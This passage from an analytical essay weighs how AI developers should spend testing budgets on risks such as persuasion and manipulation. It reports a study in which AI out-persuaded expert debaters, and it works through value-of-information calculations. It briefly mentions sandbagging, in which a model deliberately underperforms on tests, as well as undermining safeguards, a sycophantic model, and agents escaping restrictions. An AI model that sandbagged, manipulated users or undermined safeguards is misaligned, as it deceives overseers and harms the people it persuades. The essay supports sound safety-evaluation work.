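- Severe: the harm could mean thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- Net new: people could not have caused the same harm, at the same scale or cost, with the tools of 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to repair it.

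OpenAI says that persuasion does not fit the criteria, but does not say which ones it fails. It may well fail the last criterion, because a gradual shift in public opinion is not instantaneous and may be reversible.

Requiring a risk to be measurable could permanently keep a neglected danger out of the framework. OpenAI reduces this problem with a second list, called research categories, for capabilities that don't yet qualify. One of them is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. For each category, OpenAI promises to work on better tests and describes a possible response, such as assuming the worst plausible score for a model that sandbags. It did not put persuasion on this list either. Fortune (2025) reports that some critics objected specifically to the removal of persuasion, and Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI was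 downgrading and excluding key risks.

OpenAI still has some response to persuasion risks. Its announcement of the new framework lists restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse, including covert influence operations. The company also thinks many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as standards for showing where content came from. If these measures stay in place whatever a persuasion test shows, the test has little value to OpenAI. This case differs slightly from the loop because OpenAI has a response, though one that doesn't depend on how persuasive the model is.

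Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025. The framework's thresholds are meant to identify threats that need the strictest safeguards, though Google DeepMind (2025) says it also applies safeguards before a model reaches a threshold. A strong result on a manipulation test could therefore change what DeepMind does. The EU Code also names harmful manipulation as one of its four main systemic risks, so developers that sign the Code must assess it even if their own frameworks omit it.

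Two leading companies with similar products thus reached opposite conclusions about persuasion within six months. Since DeepMind set a threshold for it, persuasion can't be obviously untestable or obviously harmless. OpenAI may still have been right, but DeepMind's choice makes OpenAI's lack of explanation more noticeable.

### How persuasive are the models?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) provides better evidence from four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute.

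In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged written messages with a human or an AI, and then rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics, and the shift in the table is the gain in agreement over that group.

| Human persuaders | Average shift, in points | AI's lead over them |
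|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The best human tournament performers and debaters could win prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters also chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. Even so, no individual debater, coached or not, had a higher estimated effect than the AI's average. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the group of humans.

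In a separate experiment with real money, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations to the charity Save the Children.

The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost immediately, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

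These results weaken any claim that persuasion can't be measured. They also bear on whether the danger is new, since no campaign could hire enough world-champion debaters to talk to every voter. They are much less informative about how severe it is. The participants had agreed to a conversation, whereas many voters would ignore a stranger's messages. The main measurement came right after the chat, so it doesn't show how long the change lasted. In a real election, rival campaigns could also use the same models against each other.

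The study had option value because it suggested a response that a developer might not have considered: limiting the length and speed of a model's replies when it argues about politics. That would probably annoy people who want a thorough answer, and it would not remove the advantage of scale, since an AI that merely matches an expert can still talk to thousands of people at once. But because it gives developers a second action to consider, further tests could have some value.

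The study also shows that outsiders can sometimes break the loop. A government institute and several universities produced the evidence without waiting for every developer to write a threshold. Outsiders can do this when a model is on sale and the test needs only volunteers and a website, but they would find it much harder to test an unreleased model or a danger that shows up only in a company's private records.

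### The case for testing only a few risks

There are serious reasons to test only some risks, starting with cost. Giving each of the 24 risks in the Delphi study a trial like the one with novices in the laboratory would cost about $46 million and require roughly 100 years of skilled work. Most of that effort would go to questions that no test of a single model can answer. Experts assigned to a risk where nobody plans to act on the result would also be unavailable for one where a company is about to make a decision.

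Tests can also reassure people without making anybody safer. Prandi and colleagues classified 813 questions as tests of whether a model shares human values, but most of them are exam questions about ethical theories. A developer could quote a high score on them, even though a model that describes a moral theory perfectly can still deceive its users. If nobody has agreed to act on a bad score, the company is likely to use the good ones for publicity. Leaving the risk out of the report would at least make the gap in testing visible.

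OpenAI applied a mild version of this argument to its own framework in 2025, when it removed the "low" and "medium" levels of risk, saying they had played no part in its operations. The labels might have helped outsiders follow a trend, but they didn't affect which safeguards a model needed.

Some harms are also easier to study once people are using a model. Investigators can find a covert influence campaign by tracing accounts and payments, whether its messages came from a strong model or a weak one. Economists can track unemployment better than any model test could. OpenAI argues that real use helps it notice subtle problems, such as changes in tone. With GPT-4o, two days of use revealed a problem that its tests had missed.

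Monitoring use works only if somebody can recognise the harm when it happens. The people in OpenAI's trial liked the sycophantic model, and someone skilfully manipulated by a chatbot may not know there is anything to report. Monitoring is therefore a weak substitute for testing when the harm is a change in what people believe or want. It also helps little after a developer has published a model's weights.

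The defence justifies leaving out a risk when the company gives a reason, such as low probability or a better way to track it. It does not cover the frameworks that give no reason, because readers can't tell whether the company judged manipulation unimportant or never considered it.

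## How can a testing budget leave room for risks that no decision yet depends on?

A test with no planned response can still have value, because an alarming result might lead somebody to build a safeguard, set a capability threshold or pass a law that nobody had planned. This is option value, the value of information that may make new actions possible later. The usual calculation leaves it out and so gives the test no value.

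In the worked example, the standard test is worth 6.3 at a 10 per cent chance of danger, provided that strong safeguards are ready. Suppose nobody has built them. The test still gives a positive result 27 per cent of the time, and the expected loss is then 33.3 without safeguards and 10 with them. If a positive result has a 30 per cent chance of getting the safeguards built in time, the test is worth:

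0.30 × 0.27 × (33.3 − 10) = 0.30 × 6.3 = 1.89

If designing the safeguards costs 2, the test's value falls slightly, to 1.73, because the developer pays only when a positive result leads to the work. But the formula assigns no value to safeguards that arrive late, which understates the test's value when harm builds up slowly. If there is a further 20 per cent chance that they arrive halfway through, prevent half the harm and cost half as much, the test's value rises by 0.63.

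Arrow and Fisher's quasi-option value is a different quantity with a similar name, and the OECD acknowledges that the terminology is confusing. In the earlier example about publishing a model's weights, the developer could publish or withhold from the start, and waiting kept both choices open. Here, somebody still has to create the second choice. *Information and the concept of option value* shows that quasi-option value cannot exceed the value of information in a yes-or-no decision about development. The value of the test in the example is also limited, to 6.3, even if a response is guaranteed.

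### Spending a budget of 4

Suppose a developer has a testing budget of 4 and five risk domains. Every domain has the standard losses and test quality. Each has its own harm and safeguards, so we can add the values of the tests.

| Domain | Chance of danger | Response planned? | Value of the test | Cost of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | Yes | 0 | 4 |
| B | 12% | Yes | 5.96 | 2 |
| C | 5% | Yes | 2.15 | 1 |
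| D | 20% | Yes | 4.60 | 5 |
| E | 10% | No, but a 30% chance of one after a positive result | 1.89 | 1 |

The developer should buy the tests for B, C and E, which together cost 4 and are worth 10. D's test is worth less than it costs, so the developer should refuse it even with a larger budget. A gets no test, even though it is the most dangerous domain, because the developer should add its safeguards without waiting for a result. Without option value, E's test would be worth zero and the developer would leave the last unit of money unspent.

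Some of these choices depend heavily on the estimated probabilities. If the chance of danger in C were 2.5 per cent instead of 5, its test would be worth 0.075, less than its cost of 1. E's test stops being worthwhile if the chance of a response falls below 16 per cent. Testing B is a much safer choice, because even if B's chance of danger were halved, the test would be worth 2.98, more than its cost of 2.

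A's value of zero also depends on its safeguards already existing. Suppose they don't, and only a positive result could get them built, again with a 30 per cent chance. The test in A would then be worth 11.85, more than B, C and E combined, and it should take the whole budget. A high chance of danger is therefore a reason to skip a test only where somebody can and will act without one. But in a company that accepts a 50 per cent chance of danger and still builds nothing, it would be better to argue for the safeguards directly than to wait for a test.

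### Where could the 30 per cent come from?

Health economists have a similar problem, because doctors may not use a treatment even after a trial shows that it works. *What methods are currently available for incorporating implementation considerations* (Heggie, Boyd and colleagues, 2024) reviews 42 studies that deal with this. Traditional value-of-information methods assume that health services will adopt a finding fully and at once, which is unlikely. Sixteen of the studies instead build on work by Fenwick, Claxton and Sculpher, who compared the value of more research with the value of getting people to act on what they already know.

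Some later methods use experts' predictions of how quickly a treatment will spread. In one study, these predictions significantly affected the value of further research. *Subcategorizing the Expected Value of Perfect Implementation* (Johannesen, Janzon and colleagues, 2020) separates the losses from slow, low and delayed uptake, which need different remedies.

AI testers could divide the 30 per cent in the same way. For example, they might put a 60 per cent chance on somebody with authority taking up a positive result, and a 50 per cent chance on that person finishing the safeguard before the harm occurs. Different people can then estimate each part:

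- Engineers who would have to build the safeguard can estimate how long it would take. Testers who want to run the test are a worse source, because they benefit from an optimistic answer.
- Forecasters can estimate whether a regulator or a board will act by a certain date, and somebody can check later whether they were right.
- Records of earlier models can show how many surprising findings led to a change, and how many months it took.

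Chou and colleagues recommend keeping records of inconclusive, abandoned and screened-out ideas, because otherwise an organisation may mostly document its successes and memorable failures. A testing team that remembers only the findings that led to a new safeguard will overestimate the chance that a finding will prompt a response.

The chance of danger needs an estimate too. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI lists sources it can use to assess risk without running a new test, including outside research, consultation with experts, experience with other deployed models, and monitoring after release. For a risk that nobody has tested, these may be the only sources available.

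None of these sources is very reliable. For instance, experts and forecasters badly overestimated how many people would succeed in the novice trial. But to decide about E, a developer needs to know only whether the chance of a response is above 16 per cent, so people who put it at 20 and 50 per cent can agree to run the test.

A test's value is proportional to the chance that someone would respond to its result, so if 10 and 50 per cent seem equally plausible, the test is worth the same as if the chance were known to be 30 per cent. A wide range of estimates is therefore not in itself a reason to refuse a test. A biased average is a bigger problem because it misstates the test's value. If an estimate falls close to the break-even point, the testers should first ask the person who would have to act whether they would do so, since a conversation costs much less than a test.

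Bova and colleagues suggest another precaution for tests of dangers that models do not yet pose. Before testing, testers write down what results they would expect if their current estimates are right and what they would expect if the estimates are biased. They then move money between tests based on the results. An early result can therefore correct the budget even if it doesn't lead to a safeguard.

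### Exploring and exploiting

Decision theorists call this a trade-off between exploiting, which means spending on what already looks valuable, and exploring, which means spending to find out what else might be. Exploring means giving up whatever the money would otherwise have bought. With a budget of 4, the developer can run E's test without giving up anything worthwhile. With a budget of 3, it would have to give up C's test, worth 2.15, and should do so only if the chance of a response in E is above 34 per cent.

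This comparison covers a single round of testing, but the benefits of exploration often come later. Suppose a preliminary study of a neglected domain costs 1 and has a 10 per cent chance of revealing another domain like B, where each round of testing gains 3.96 after costs. The study's expected benefit is 0.40 if the developer uses the discovery in only one round, which is less than the study costs, and 1.19 if the developer uses it in three rounds, which is more.

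How long people will use a finding can matter more than anything else in the calculation. *Using value of information methods to determine the optimal sample size* considers a possible trial of alcohol treatment for people with HIV in East Africa. If health services used the treatment for 20 years, perfect information about it would be worth up to $14.8 million. If they used it for only 5 or 10 years, that information would be worth nothing at the prices recommended for the region, so the trial would not be worth running.

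Results about a particular AI model go out of date much faster than that, so exploration should aim at findings that will outlast the model, such as which dangers to test for regularly and which methods work. A study that only establishes how manipulative one current model is would be a poor choice.

Exploring early is also better. Bova and colleagues point out that testers who start late have less time to build their tests and know less about how quickly the danger is growing, so they may put the tests in the wrong place. But a team that can run only a handful of trials should mostly use what it already knows. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury found that, within a single test, random exploration helped at moderate budgets.

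### Four ways to make room

A developer might set aside a tenth of its testing budget for risks that no decision yet depends on. Companies have long done something similar with research. *What Is Not a Real Option* (Adner and Levinthal, 2004) describes "slack search", in which an organisation has a norm for how much to spend on exploration and lets staff pursue modest ideas without senior managers' approval. Anyone who finds something promising must then persuade those managers to pay for more work on it.

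Reserving a share of the budget works even when nobody can estimate the chance of a response. But there is no formula for its size, managers can easily take money from it before a launch, and staff may spend it on their favourite subjects. Spending part of it at random would help with the last problem. Chou and colleagues recommend that companies that use an AI model to screen product ideas audit a random subset of the ideas it rejects. A testing team could similarly run one randomly chosen rejected test each year. If the results often surprise the team, its estimates are probably bad.

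The developer could run a cheap check in every domain. Suppose a quick check costs 0.25, flags 60 per cent of dangerous models and clears 80 per cent of safe ones. In a domain like E, it is worth 1.08. E's full test is worth 1.89, but for the same price the developer could check four such domains and gain 4.32. This assumes that the engineers could respond to several alarms at once, which may be optimistic.

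Minimum coverage is wasteful in domains where danger is unlikely. At a 5 per cent chance of danger, the quick check is worth slightly less than it costs, and below about 3.6 per cent a positive result wouldn't justify strong safeguards even if they were ready. In those domains the check is useful only if a positive result would lead to a better test. The light evaluations in the EU Code work this way. But like any rule about covering every domain, they only work for risks that somebody has already listed.

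**Part of the budget can go to looking for risks that nobody has listed.** Testers can give skilled people or long-running agents a model and plenty of time, and ask them to report anything strange. In a similar way, staff who used OpenAI's long-running model accidentally exposed behaviour that existing tests had missed.

Open-ended probing can't show that a model is safe, because nobody knows what the testers failed to try. It also gives no score to compare with the next model's. It is best used to find new domains to add to the list, so that testers can then build a proper test for each. None of the 12 frameworks described earlier commits to doing this.

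Drafting a response before the test can make the test more valuable. In domain E, each ten-percentage-point increase in the chance of a response adds 0.63 to the test's value. If the developer spends 0.5 on a plan that raises the chance from 30 to 60 per cent, the test's value doubles to 3.78. The plan might name an engineer, describe a filter and estimate how long it would take to build. Sometimes nobody will be able to think of a useful response, and the developer can then skip the test and save its cost.

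A draft could also narrow people's thinking too early. The persuasion experiments suggested limiting the length and speed of a model's replies, which few people would have planned beforehand. So the draft should make it more likely that somebody acts, but leave open what they do.

OpenAI's research categories combine parts of several of these methods, since the company promises to work on tests and possible responses for risks that don't yet qualify for tracking. The 2025 list, in OpenAI's announcement, consists of:

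- long-range autonomy
- sandbagging
- autonomous replication and adaptation
- undermining safeguards
- nuclear and radiological risks

The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* describes these as emerging risks that people understand poorly or can't yet test well. Listing them is a good way to keep them from being overlooked just because the methods for testing them are weak. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, also approves of the categories, but its author worries that models will undermine safeguards in ways that might be hard to notice.

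A list like this keeps a risk from being forgotten but doesn't guarantee that anyone will spend money on it. The list may also change, because OpenAI was rewriting the whole framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

A developer that can name a plausible response should usually draft it first, because drafting takes little effort and makes the test more valuable. Quick checks suit listed domains that may be near a threshold. A small reserved share of the budget can then fund the probing, which none of the calculations can justify in advance.

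### Can option value justify any test?

Almost any result might eventually lead somebody to act. A team that wants to run a test can always claim a 20 per cent chance of a response, which is enough to justify the test in E, and nobody can prove the claim wrong. If option value justifies every test, the developer no longer has a way to choose between them.

Adner and Levinthal make this objection to a popular business idea, the "real option", in which a company makes a small investment now, such as a pilot project, to gain the opportunity to make a larger one later. The idea comes from finance, where an option gives its owner the right to buy or sell something at a fixed price. Unlike a research project, a financial option has a market price, a value that its owner's actions don't affect, and a known expiry date.

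A real option lets a company invest in stages, but this limits losses only if the company will abandon the project when the news is bad. Adner and Levinthal argue that companies find this very hard. A trial can show that a new technology works in one market, but no trial can rule out success in another market or after another year of improvements. Adner and Levinthal call this the "impossibility of proving failure". Managers also have different interests, since an executive with many projects can drop one without much trouble, while the manager of that project may lose status or a career. At one company they spoke to, projects on "death row" were repeatedly allowed to continue.

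Safety testers are in a similar position. If a manipulation test finds nothing, the team can blame its prompts, its volunteers or the age of the model, and it may be right. But the option value of 1.89 is for a single run. Suppose the team repeats the test twice, at full cost, whenever the first result is negative, and gets the same result each time. The first result is negative 73 per cent of the time, so the expected cost rises from 1 to 2.46, which is more than the test is worth.

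The same numbers can help the team decide when to repeat a test. After a negative result, the chance of danger is 1.4 per cent. With a 30 per cent chance of a response, another test that costs 1 is worthwhile only if the chance of danger is above 6.4 per cent. The team should therefore have to explain why the chance is now that high. Wanting to be thorough is not a good enough reason to repeat the test, but a much more capable model or a serious flaw in the first test might be.

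Adner and Levinthal recommend milestones, strict deadlines and formal decisions about whether to continue. For an exploratory test, this means that the proposal should name who might act, what they might do, by when, and which result would end the work. "The findings will inform future debates about governance" names none of these. A better proposal for a study of political persuasion might read as follows:

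| Part of the claim | Hypothetical entry |
|---|---|
| Who might act | The head of product at the developer |
| What they might do | Limit the length and speed of the model's replies about politics |
| By when | Before the next major release, in six months |
| Result that would support acting | People's opinions are still at least 3 points different a month after the conversation |
| Result that would end the work | The difference after a month is clearly below 1 point |

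An intermediate result would allow only one larger trial. The deadline matters because the next release may bring a different model, and a limit set after an election can't protect it. If the possible response is a law, the proposal should name a committee that expects to consider a bill, since legislators as a group have no deadline.

A proposer could still invent good answers to get money. The head of product can partly guard against this by confirming, before the test starts, that such a limit is possible and that they would consider it if the test showed a 3-point difference. If the proposer can't find anyone willing to confirm this, the chance of a response is probably much lower than 30 per cent.

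Adner and Levinthal acknowledge that strict rules for abandoning projects are efficient but involve a real sacrifice. A project that fails at its original aim may reveal a possibility nobody had imagined, and a team that has to stop on a fixed date may never follow it up. Other scholars treated this as a matter of better management. Adner and Levinthal (2004) replied in *Real options and real tradeoffs* that experiments which discover new possibilities pose a different problem from investments whose possible next steps are known from the start.

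The two kinds of exploration therefore need different controls. A test of a named risk with a possible response should meet the four-part standard and compete with B, C and D for money. Open-ended probing can't meet that standard, since nobody knows what it will find, so it needs a spending limit instead. If probing finds something alarming, the team can write a new proposal with its own deadline rather than extend the old project. An urgent danger, such as an agent already escaping its restrictions, should go straight to the people who can stop it.

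The paperwork should stay short. Chou and colleagues disagreed among themselves about how much structure to require before an experiment, because detailed forms can produce false precision and annoy people into answering carelessly. As a compromise, they suggest asking for very little and giving something useful in return, such as an automatic calculation of how many participants a study needs.

A funder can check whether the rules work by looking at which projects the team has stopped. Adner and Levinthal expect companies that use real options properly to abandon more projects, and sooner, than other companies. If a testing team has run exploratory projects for years without ending one after a negative result, the funder should doubt the team's next claim about option value.
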